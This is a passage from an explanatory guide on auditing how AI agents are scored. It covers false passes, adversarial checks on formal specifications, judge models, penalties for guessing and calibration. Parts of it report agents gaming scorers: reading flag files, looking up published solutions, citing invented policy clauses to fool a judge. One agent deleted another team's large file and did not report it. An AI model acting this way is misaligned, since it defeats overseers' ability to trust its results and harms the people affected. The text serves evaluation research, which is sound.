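An auditor can look for all of these faults by giving the scorer outputs whose correctness is already known. For the refund agent, the procedure might go like this:

1. Run the scorer on an agent that does nothing, and then on one that refuses every request and one that approves every request. Every pass for the first agent needs an explanation.
2. Collect 100 decisions known to be wrong and 100 known to be right, and count how many of each the scorer passes. The wrong ones should include near misses, such as a refund approved on day 31 of a 30-day limit.
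3. Ask someone who didn't build the scorer to write a wrong decision that passes, with any explanation they like attached.
4. Read a random sample of the real agent's passes by hand, including the record of how the agent reached each decision.
5. Send doubtful passes to a second judge model from another family, meaning one that a different company developed, and have a person settle any disagreement.

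The results of step 2 depend heavily on where the wrong examples come from. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks in which information, such as the location of a clinic appointment, changes while they work. To check the scorer, the researchers ran it on deliberately corrupted records of agents' runs. It accepted none of the 26 corrupted records whose designers worked from the written rules alone. Of 39 records from an external source, it caught 25 and missed 14, while simple checks of the logs caught only four. An auditor who had tried only the first set would have estimated the false-pass rate at zero.

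They also gave the scorer valid records, which it should have accepted. Without them, an auditor could mistake a scorer that rejects everything for one that correctly catches every wrong answer. Kadu and colleagues let each check return "pass", "violation" or "monitor error", and didn't count a check as a pass if it could not reach a verdict.

Trial runs can expose faults that nobody thought to look for. When Zhu and colleagues ran agents on CVE-Bench, the agents succeeded suspiciously often at one type of attack. The attack was supposed to make a website contact a forbidden server, but the agents could contact the server themselves. Once the researchers closed this shortcut, success rates fell by 10%. They recommend looking at any odd pattern in early results, such as agents that succeed only on the hardest tasks.

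### Passing patches that are still wrong

Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Yu and others, which found that agents could pass the ordinary tests without a correct repair on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 7.7% of those in a smaller set, SWE-bench Lite. These false passes made 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard wrong.

Ma and colleagues searched harder and found many more. They ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 85.0% of its repairs passed the official tests. For each of these 425 repairs, a language model then tried to write a new test that the repair would fail and the developers' repair would pass. It succeeded for about 134 of them (31.5%), which shows that those repairs behaved differently from the developers' on some input. The share of the 500 tasks with a repair that passed every test fell to 58.2%.

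Some of those may not be false passes. A bug report may not specify how the code should behave on an unusual input, in which case both repairs could be acceptable. Ma and colleagues also reexamined only the passes, so their audit could lower the score but not raise it. OpenAI's review of failed tasks had the opposite bias and found that the same benchmark rejects valid repairs. The true success rate on SWE-bench Verified is therefore uncertain in both directions, though a few unusual cases could not explain a gap of 27 points.

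### Attacking a formal specification

Ma and colleagues wanted a better check than testing, so they wrote a *formal specification* for each task, a mathematical statement of what the repaired code must do. A program called a verifier can then check a proof that the code meets the specification on every input the specification covers.

The specification itself can still require too little. In one task, a plotting library cuts off part of a histogram because it calculates the plot's edges from a simplified set of points. The specification for the repair requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and each side of the box to touch at least one. Without the second condition, a program that always drew an enormous box would satisfy the specification, and the proof that it did would be sound.

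Ma and colleagues first ran automatic checks that verification rejected incorrect code. They required the original, buggy code to fail, along with most versions of the correct code in which they had changed a single operator, for example from "less than" to "greater than". They then assigned four adversarial roles to language models, which worked separately from the construction process and could not see the developers' repair.

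| Role | What the attacker tries to find | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | A wrong program that satisfies the specification | 2 |
| Faithfulness | A situation in which the specification and the bug report disagree | 0 |
| Fidelity | A step at which the verified program and the actual repair might behave differently | 2 |
| Disclosure | A way to reconstruct the repair from the specification alone | 18 |

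Each role examined about 3,000 specifications, because Ma and colleagues wrote several for each task, in different languages, and included tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The fidelity role is necessary because the verifier checks a model of the repair, often in another programming language, rather than the Python code that runs. The disclosure role exists because future agents may receive the specification, which shouldn't reveal the answer.

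If the strength attacker claimed to have a wrong program that satisfied the specification, the researchers ran the verifier on the program rather than relying on the attacker's report. When an attack succeeded during construction, they revised the specification and kept the attack as a permanent test. An auditor of the refund agent can do the same with every wrong decision that gets past the judge.

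The researchers had already fixed the specifications that earlier attacks broke, so the low counts in the table are little guide to how common weak specifications are. Specifications that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote without seeing the developers' repair are a better indication, and only 56% of them passed a similar audit. Just 3.9% of the model's specifications let a buggy program through on the functions they covered, but 42.5% left out part of what the bug report required. An auditor who asks a model to write tests or marking criteria should therefore look first for missing requirements.

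A correct specification also raised the share of the agent's repairs that passed the official tests from 85.0% to 95.1%. Requiring a proof as well lowered that share by only 0.9 points. When the agent received a structured specification in plain English, 97.8% of its repairs passed the tests, but only 80.0% survived the search for counterexamples. The two groups went through different checks, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, many of the false passes seem to have occurred because the agent didn't know precisely what the code had to do.

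### Asking a second judge

Few tasks have a formal specification, and nobody could write one for whether a reply was helpful. Auditors usually have a judge model mark such tasks, and a second judge can check the first. Liu and colleagues tried this on OmniStepBench, which contains 233 tasks from 22 older benchmarks. They ran 42 models on it, in 9,218 runs.

On tasks that required judgement, the first judge received the task, a summary of what the agent had done, the files it had produced and a marking guide. Fixed rules then flagged suspicious scores, such as points for a run with missing files. A second judge from another model family reviewed each flagged case with the full record of the run. If this judge found that the evidence did not support the score, the score became zero.

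The second judge removed 143 positive scores. That is 1.6% of all runs, but the rate among judge-scored runs must be higher, since some tasks used only automatic scoring. Other false passes probably remained, because the second judge saw only the scores that the rules had flagged. It could also only cancel a score or leave it unchanged, so a run that deserved partial credit could keep too high a score. It also saw the first judge's score and reasons, which could have influenced it. An auditor can avoid this by withholding both from the second judge.

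The second judge should come from another model family because judges with similar training may make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two judges passes 20% of wrong decisions. If their errors are unrelated, both will pass only 4% of wrong decisions, but if they always make the same errors, the figure stays at 20%. An auditor can measure this overlap by running both judges on the same set of known-wrong decisions and counting how many both pass.

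### Correcting the score

An auditor who has measured a scorer's errors can correct for them. Suppose a judge model grades 1,000 of the refund agent's decisions and passes 920. In the auditor's tests, the same judge passed 20 of 100 decisions known to be wrong and 99 of 100 known to be right.

Let $p$ be the true share of correct decisions, $t$ the *true-pass rate* (the share of right decisions that the judge passes) and $f$ the *false-pass rate* (the share of wrong decisions that it passes). The observed pass rate $q$ is a mixture of the two:

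$$q = t\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q - f}{t - f} = \frac{0.92 - 0.20}{0.99 - 0.20} = \frac{0.72}{0.79} \approx 91.1\%$$

So about 911 of the decisions were right and 89 were wrong. The judge passed about 18 of the wrong ones and failed about nine of the right ones. The judge passes one wrong decision in five, but this hardly changes the score because the agent makes few wrong decisions. The correction is much larger on harder tasks. If the same judge had passed only 40% of the decisions, about 25% would actually have been right.

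The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on how accurately the two rates were measured. With a sample of 100, a measured true-pass rate of 99% could be anywhere from about 94.6% to 99.8%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. With those two values, the formula gives a true rate between 90.2% and 96.5%, so the auditor can't say whether the agent meets the developer's threshold of 95%. If the judge passed 990 of 1,000 known-right decisions, the range would shrink to between 90.6% and 92.1%, and the agent would fall short. The false-pass rate matters less here, because its range of about 13% to 29% moves the answer only between 90.0% and 91.8%. For an agent that is usually right, the auditor should therefore spend more effort testing the scorer with right answers than with wrong ones. The sample of 1,000 decisions adds some further uncertainty.

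If $t$ equals $f$, the judge passes right and wrong decisions equally often, so the formula's denominator is zero and the score contains no information. If $q$ is lower than $f$, the result is negative, which may mean that the agent's mistakes are easier to spot than the ones the auditor used for testing.

### When the system learns what passes

The correction assumes that the judge treats the agent's wrong decisions much like the auditor's 100 examples. Training can break that assumption. Suppose the developer trains the agent further and uses the judge's marks as the reward. The agent picks up the habit of citing invented policy clauses, which the judge usually believes. Only 80% of its decisions are now right, but the judge passes 90% of the wrong ones. The observed pass rate becomes

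$$q = 0.99 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.20 = 97.2\%$$

If the auditor still uses the old false-pass rate of 20%, the formula gives a corrected score of $0.772 / 0.79 = 97.7\%$. Both the raw and corrected scores have gone up even though the agent has become much worse.

Reading a random sample of passes would reveal the problem. A sample of 100 would have included about two wrong decisions before the extra training and 18 or 19 afterwards. This works because the reader checks the agent's own mistakes instead of the auditor's examples. However, it can't rule out rare errors. If the reader finds nothing wrong in 100 passes, up to 3% of all passes could still be false.

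Agents do exploit scorers, and how often depends strongly on the model. The security company Gray Swan publishes results from its own tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures for other models, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

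Small differences in this ranking may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates apply only to Gray Swan's scenarios, so an auditor can't use them in the formula for another test. But they range from under 1% to over 60%, so a false-pass rate measured on one model may be badly wrong for another.

In cybersecurity tests, cheating can account for a large share of the score. These tests often ask an agent to break into a system and retrieve a secret string called a flag. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 such tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the flag from the test's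 own files. Without the cheated passes, the rate was 26.1%. Cheating inflated some models' pass rates as much as fivefold.

A scorer that checks only the final answer could not have caught this, because the stolen flags were correct. NIST calls one form of this problem *solution contamination*, in which the agent uses information that the test's designers did not intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the real situation. To detect it, someone has to read the record of the run and see how the agent got its answer.

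Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. Under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still had passes that involved cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. The models also searched the web for solutions less and probed the test's infrastructure more, so an auditor who monitored only web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

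Earlier audits had found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites NIST's finding of cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Part of the gap may arise because NIST's figure is a share of all logs, while Dreadnode's 37.1% is a share of passes. The studies also used different models and detection methods. NIST had people confirm every case it reported, but warns that its software may have missed others.

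A cheating detector is itself a scorer and needs the same kind of testing. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to review each run for cheating. It checked this monitor against cheating that people had identified by hand, and it treats the cheating rates the monitor finds as lower bounds. Five models the institute tested in July 2026 all tried to cheat, in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, according to 茄子's Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (2026). Asking the models about their behaviour afterwards is a poor substitute for reading the record. When the institute asked, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

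### How strict a scorer should be

An auditor could make the scorer stricter, but a stricter scorer also rejects more right answers. Suppose the auditor tells the judge to pass a refund decision only if the agent also cites the correct policy clause. The share of wrong decisions that pass falls from 20% to 6%, but the share of right ones that pass also falls, from 99% to 93%, because some right decisions come with a careless explanation. The raw score may become more or less accurate, depending on how often the agent is right.

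| True share of correct decisions | Score from the lenient judge | Score from the strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| 91.1% | 92.0% | 85.3% |
| 30.0% | 43.7% | 32.1% |

For the good agent, the lenient judge's score is much closer to the truth, because most of the agent's decisions are right and the strict judge wrongly rejects 7% of those. For the bad agent, the strict judge's score is closer. A lenient scorer therefore overstates the performance of weak systems by nearly half and narrows the apparent gap between them and strong ones.

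The formula recovers the true rate from either judge if the measured error rates are accurate. The strict judge is the better choice if the shop wants to act on individual passes, for instance by paying refunds without further review. It is also safer if the developer will train the agent on the judge's marks, because it makes fewer wrong decisions for the agent to discover and exploit.

A scorer can also become too strict by accident. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, and some of its scorers check for particular elements on real websites. After the sites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks in its web-browser section stopped working. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. Ma and colleagues guarded against both errors by having attackers look for correct behaviour that a specification would reject and wrong programs that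 it would accept. Among the specifications that the model wrote for itself, 13.1% rejected intended behaviour, over three times the share that accepted a buggy program.

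## Scoring answers and findings so that guessing does not pay

Even a scorer that never makes a mistake can reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. A system that is 30% sure of its answer earns 0.3 points on average by giving it, and 0 if it *abstains* (declines to answer). Guessing would score higher than abstaining even at 1% confidence, however much harm a wrong answer might do.

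The refund agent can abstain by referring a request to an employee. If the answer key accepts only "approve" or "refuse" for that request, the referral counts as a failure, and the agent would score better on average by guessing at random.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of marking helps explain *hallucinations*, the plausible falsehoods that language models state with confidence. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They start with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

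Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but developers also tune and choose models by their benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues prove that if abstaining scores 0 and an answer scores either 0 or 1, abstaining is never the best choice, because some answer has an expected score above 0 whatever probabilities the system assigns. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing false statements.

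*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026; revised version in *Nature*) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

o4-mini wins on accuracy, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers.

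They also tried a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers, but their accuracy also fell (from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, however, it raised Gemini's average score from 0.43 to 0.52.

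*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disputes this account of hallucination, arguing that the structure of transformers causes the problem and that incentives change only how it appears. It proposes an external program that checks each statement and abstains when it can't confirm one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the original paper, also treats abstention as the remedy, so the two sides disagree more about the cause than about the remedy.

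Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the incentive explanation on 900 questions, using open models at several stages of training. Models that had only learned to imitate text invented citations 4.8% of the time, compared with 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate in the further-trained models but not, overall, in the others. However, Naboulsi had predicted that training would raise the rate most where inventing a citation was most tempting, and it didn't. The models may just have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to cite something. Proving that rewards cause the behaviour would require changing the rewards during training.

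An auditor doesn't need to settle this debate. Right-or-wrong marking favours systems that guess, whatever made them guess.

### How large the penalty should be

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let $p$ be the system's chance of being right and $L$ the penalty for being wrong. Answering then earns, on average,

$$p - (1-p)L$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when $p > L/(1+L)$. If the auditor wants answers only above some confidence $t$, setting $t = L/(1+L)$ and solving for $L$ gives

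$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, and the *Nature* version has 3.) The guess at 30% confidence now scores an average of $0.3 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$. Thresholds of 50% and 90% require penalties of 1 and 9, respectively.

Giving one point for a right answer, $t$ points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentives. Kalai and colleagues use this version because people find it easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, answering raises your expected score only when you are more than 75% sure.

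The threshold should reflect what mistakes cost. Suppose a wrong refund decision costs the shop $20 and a referral costs $5 of an employee's time. If a decision has probability $p$ of being right, making it costs $20(1-p)$ dollars on average, which is less than $5 only if $p$ is above 75%. The shop should therefore use a penalty of 3.

Two agents handle the same 500 requests, each with a single right decision. The first agent decides every request and gets 440 right. The second refers 100 requests, decides the other 400 and gets 392 right. The first has the higher accuracy, 88.0% against 78.4%. With the penalty, however, the first scores $440 - 3 \times 60 = 260$ and the second scores $392 - 3 \times 8 = 368$. The second also costs the shop less, with $660 for its mistakes and referrals against $1,200 for the first agent's mistakes.

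Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an *open rubric*. Some human exams do this, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Without a stated penalty, the question doesn't determine how cautious a system should be. With one, answering whenever confidence exceeds the threshold is the best behaviour at every threshold. An auditor can ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the system abstains more as the penalty rises. As the researchers acknowledge, however, real users seldom specify a threshold.

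Telling a model how wrong answers are scored can greatly change how often it answers. GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered when it had no scoring rule, but only 1.5% when the instructions said that wrong answers carried no penalty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports in its experimental details that the model's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, which put it ahead of o4-mini.

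Models respond less well to high penalties. The four leading models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded even less to the penalty. The models almost never abstained when the penalty was varied from 0.1 to 100, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini averaged −0.54 for penalties of 10 or more, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Its score rose to −0.09 when the researchers applied the correct threshold to the model's stated confidence.

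The shop could therefore have the agent state its confidence in each decision, and have separate software refer any request decided with less than 75% confidence. This safeguard is only as reliable as the stated confidence, so the auditor has to score the confidence too.

### Scoring a stated probability

A *proper scoring rule* is a way of marking probabilities under which a system does best, on average, by stating what it actually believes. The best-known one is the *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If a system states a probability $q$ that its answer is right, its score is

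$$(q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose the system really has a 30% chance of being right:

| Stated probability | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The honest statement has the lowest average. This holds for any true probability $p$, because the average score equals

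$$p(q-1)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The choice of $q$ doesn't affect the second term, and the first term is smallest when $q = p$. Squaring the error is essential. If the score were the distance between $q$ and $y$, the system in the example would average 0.42 by honestly reporting 30% and 0.30 by reporting 0%, so the rule would reward it for understating its confidence.

A system that always states 50% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.25, even though its confidence gives no information about which answers are right. Wang and colleagues report Brier scores for ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, and all ten scored worse than 0.25, from 0.33 for GPT-5-nano to 0.79 for Google's small Gemma-3n-E4B. These are 2025 models, and the questions were chosen to be hard, but the result shows why an auditor should compare a system's stated confidence with its accuracy before relying on it.

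The Brier score also has a loophole. A system that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time gets a perfect score of 0. Kalai and colleagues make a similar complaint about *calibration error*, which measures the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. An auditor can close the loophole by giving each answer one point if it is right and none if it is wrong, then subtracting its Brier score. A system still gets its best average score by stating its true probability $p$ of being right. That average is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with accuracy from 0 at 0% to 0.09 at 30% and 0.81 at 90%.

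A threshold suits a system that must either act or refer the request, like the refund agent. It is also safer when users are likely to ignore a low-confidence warning. Stated confidence is better when several people will use the answer and mistakes cost them different amounts. If the agent is 80% sure, a bookshop might accept its decision, while a jeweller might want an employee to review anything below 95%. Stated confidence also helps an auditor decide which answers to check first.

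### What current measurements show

Some published rankings now subtract points for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A wrong answer subtracts as much from the net score as a right answer adds, and abstentions score zero. This is a penalty of 1, or a confidence threshold of 50%. A net score of 100 would mean every answer was right, and 0 means equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

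When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, leading models scored slightly above 0. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed the questions that had become too easy. The model answers 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it answers about 12% incorrectly and leaves about 9% unanswered or partly answered. With the same answers and a penalty of 9, it would score about $79 - 9 \times 12 = -29$. It might abstain more if it were told about the larger penalty, but a high net score on its own does not make a model suitable for work that requires 90% confidence.

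Artificial Analysis also publishes a *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct. For Claude Fable 5.2, the figures above imply a rate of more than half. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third lowest, 8%. On an older set of questions, another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%. Such small models can't know many of the answers, so they probably get low rates by abstaining. A model that never answered would have a rate of 0%, so the hallucination rate means little without the accuracy.

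Researchers who study abstention report a similar pair of figures, *coverage* (the share of questions a system answers) and *selective risk* (the share of those answers that are wrong). In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) used both to study how models handle underspecified questions. They asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version with the main subject missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

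The models answered 98.3% of the complete questions, and 39.1% of those answers were wrong. When the subject was missing from a question, they asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time and answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong. If each wrong answer had lost a point, the models would have scored slightly below zero on the incomplete questions, so asking for clarification every time would have scored higher.

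The wording of the answers would have given a user little warning of errors. Across both versions, 24.7% of wrong answers contained a hedge, such as "I think" or "might", compared with 11.1% of right answers. That difference is too small to be much use. Given one right answer and one wrong one, choosing the more hedged answer as the wrong one would be correct only 56% of the time, with ties decided by coin toss. Of the 471 answers to incomplete questions, only 27 stated an assumption about the missing subject or mentioned that something was missing.

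The study covered no commercial models, and it ran the reasoning models at their lowest reasoning setting, so the rates may not apply to the best current systems. Both human raters also marked requests for clarification as wrong answers at first, a mistake other auditors could easily make. They agreed on 92.5% of the answers that both had marked, so a consistency check didn't reveal the problem. Sadi and colleagues found it by comparing the labels with the written rules, and changed 247 labels to abstentions. An auditor who wants to credit abstention should check that the scorer recognises it.

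An audit can also cause guessing by requiring an answer. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), AI agents searched a folder of financial documents and had to answer when their search budget ran out. With irrelevant documents in the folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 88% of the time when it chose to answer and 44% when it was forced to. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 87% and 72%. Sánchez warns that some of the study's conclusions depend on how the answers were graded. Auditors should still count forced answers separately, because in real work the agent could have told its user that it had not found the evidence.

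### Marking an auditor's findings

The same incentives apply to auditors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests AI auditing agents on models that each have one planted behaviour. An agent ends its investigation with ten predictions and succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour.

Suppose an auditor lists ten different behaviours, each with a 6% chance of being the planted one. Only one can be right, so the chances add up and the auditor succeeds 60% of the time, even though at least nine of the ten predictions are always wrong. An auditor who could make only one of these predictions would succeed 6% of the time.

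The 6% is an invented figure, and AuditBench's agents questioned each model at length before making their predictions, so this arithmetic does not show that they were guessing. The ten-prediction rule is reasonable for comparing auditing tools, which is the benchmark's purpose, because every tool gets the same number of predictions. But the shop's managers can't tell from a success rate under this rule how far to trust a single finding.

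There are several other ways to mark findings. The table compares average scores for two auditors, one who submits the ten guesses and one who submits a single finding with an 80% chance of being right.

| Marking rule | Ten guesses at 6% each | One finding at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| One point if any finding is right | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| One finding only, no penalty | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| One point for a true finding, minus 3 for each false one | −27.6 | 0.20 |
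| One point for a true finding, minus the Brier score for each finding | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Limiting the auditor to one finding removes most of the benefit of guessing, but it doesn't suit a real audit, where a refund agent may have five faults. It also gives the auditor no reason to admit doubt. Asking for a probability with each finding solves both problems. In the last row, each of the ten guesses scores only $0.06^2 = 0.0036$ points on average if the auditor honestly gives it a 6% chance. If the auditor claimed to be 90% sure of one of those guesses, it would lose 0.70 points on average.

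Deducting points for false findings is simpler and discourages long lists. A small deduction is enough. At 0.1 points per false finding, the ten guesses score $0.6 - 9.4 \times 0.1 = -0.34$ on average. Deductions also make it possible to score audits of sound systems, where every reported fault is false and reporting nothing earns the best score.

A penalty for false findings could also fall on an auditor who is right. As the discussion of Hubinger's auditing game showed, an auditor may find a real fault that nobody planted, and the answer key won't include it. Someone should therefore check an unexpected finding before deducting points for it.

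The auditor can make this check easier by demonstrating the fault. Suppose the auditor suspects that the refund agent approves late requests when customers threaten legal action. The auditor could write 20 late requests that mention a lawyer, then make a copy of each with the mention removed. If the agent approves 18 of the first group and three of the second, the managers can confirm the finding by running the same 40 requests, without relying on the auditor's confidence or an answer key.

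Sánchez argues for a similar rule for AI agents that answer questions from documents. Each claim should come with a *receipt*, a reference to the file that supports it, because the person who signs off on the answer can check a receipt but not the agent's confidence.

Demonstrations have limits too. An auditor who tests forty unfounded suspicions, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, can expect two to pass. If the auditor repeated every successful test on new requests, any unfounded suspicion would pass both times in only about one in ten such audits. Some faults are also hard to demonstrate, such as those that appear only on a particular date or only when the agent has access to real bank accounts. For those, an auditor may be able to offer only a probability and the evidence behind it.

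A good marking scheme can combine these rules by having the auditor attach a probability to every finding and demonstrate the findings that the managers will act on. The marker then scores the probabilities, including those given for systems with no planted fault.

### Silence, false modesty and early warnings

Penalties can make a system or an auditor too cautious. If a false finding loses nine points and a true one earns one, an auditor who is 85% sure of a fault will score better on average by not reporting it, which is the wrong choice if the fault could bankrupt the shop.

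How much useful information users lose when a model declines to answer depends on the case. Without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini withheld most of its answers on SimpleQA. When it had to guess, it answered an extra 5.8% of questions correctly and an extra 55.9% incorrectly. Only about 9% of the answers it had withheld were right, so users lost little from its caution. Some evidence also suggests that developers can train models to be cautious without making them too cautious. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

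An auditor can tell when a system is too cautious by reporting coverage next to the error rate. Auditors can also be too cautious about reporting faults, so a report of "no faults found" should list what the auditor examined, and any scheme for scoring auditors should count missed faults as well as false alarms.

Another worry is that developers can train a system to sound suitably uncertain. If a judge model gives higher scores to answers with phrases such as "I may be wrong", it would reward a system for adding them to every answer. Naboulsi found something similar with citations. A model trained to rate answers only by surface features of their citations, without checking whether the sources existed, rated the further-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

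Scoring stated confidence against checked answers makes unearned confidence less rewarding. In a chart-reading test by Sánchez, the less accurate model was the more confident one, so a reader who relied on stated confidence would have trusted it more. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average confidence of 97.8% and was right 84.3% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 stated an average of 89.3% and was right 97.1% of the time.

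An agent's stated confidence can match its average accuracy without helping anyone find its mistakes. Suppose the refund agent is right on every routine request and on 60% of unusual ones, and half of all requests are unusual. If it reported 80% confidence every time, that would match its overall accuracy and give a Brier score of 0.16. If it reported 100% for routine requests and 60% for unusual ones, the score would improve to 0.12, and the shop would know which requests to check.

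Finally, a strict rule against guesses could suppress early warnings. Suppose it takes an employee one day to investigate a suspicion, and a fault that nobody catches loses the shop 25 days of work. Any suspicion with more than a 4% chance of being right is then worth investigating, including each of the 6% guesses above. The auditor should report such suspicions separately as leads, each with a probability and a note of what would confirm it. A marker should not count a lead as a detected fault.

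If a finding scores 1 when the fault is real and 0 when it isn't, subtracting the Brier score lets an auditor report a weak lead without losing points on average, provided its stated confidence is accurate. Suppose the auditor has seen the agent approve two late requests that mentioned a lawyer, and puts the chance of a real fault at 15%. If that estimate is right, reporting the lead at 15% scores about 0.02 points on average, while reporting it at 90% scores about −0.54.

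## Showing that the result holds when the test is changed

An audit score comes from one test. The auditor chose which 500 requests to draw, how to word them and which judge model would mark the decisions, and the developer mentions none of these choices in its claim. If a different choice would have led to a different conclusion, outsiders have little reason to rely on the original conclusion. The auditor therefore has to change the test and see whether the conclusion stays the same.

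An audit result is robust if other reasonable versions of the audit would lead to the same conclusion. This is separate from the robustness of the system, which is whether it keeps behaving acceptably when conditions change. Suppose the refund agent makes mistakes whenever customers write in capital letters, and three auditors with separate samples all discover this. The finding is robust even though the agent is not. If the agent instead copes with any wording, but the auditor tests it on only 20 requests, its score could easily be ten points different on the next 20 despite the agent's robustness.

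An auditor can vary seven things:

| What varies | What the auditor does in the refund audit |
|---|---|
| Sample of cases | Draws new requests, from other customers and other months |
| Repeated runs | Gives the agent the same request several times |
| Wording and format | Rephrases messages or reorders the facts, without changing the right decision |
| Scorer | Has a second judge model or a person mark the same decisions |
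| Auditor | Has someone else turn the same failures into findings |
| Software around the model | Changes the prompt, the tools or the time allowed for reasoning |
| The model's view of the situation | Makes the requests look more or less like a test |

Retraining the model is not on the list. It produces a new system to audit, because models that score alike can still behave differently.

### How far chance can move a score

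Suppose the agent decides 475 of 500 requests correctly, or 95%. If the requests are independent, so that the result on one says nothing about the result on another, the *standard error* (the typical distance between a sample's score and the true rate) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{500}} \approx 0.97 \text{ percentage points}$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.9 points, in each direction, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 93.1% to 96.9%. Even a score of 96% would not establish the developer's claim of at least 95%, because its interval starts at 94.3%. The whole interval for a 96% score would lie above 95% only if the sample had at least about 1,500 requests.

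Requests are often not independent. A customer who writes confusingly probably does so in every message, and the agent may get all of that customer's requests wrong. Suppose the 500 requests come from 50 customers with ten each, and the correlation between results for the same customer is 0.2. (At 0 there would be no connection, and at 1 all ten decisions would be right or all ten wrong.) With $m$ requests per customer and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance, which is the square of the standard error, grows by a factor of

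$$1 + (m - 1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$$

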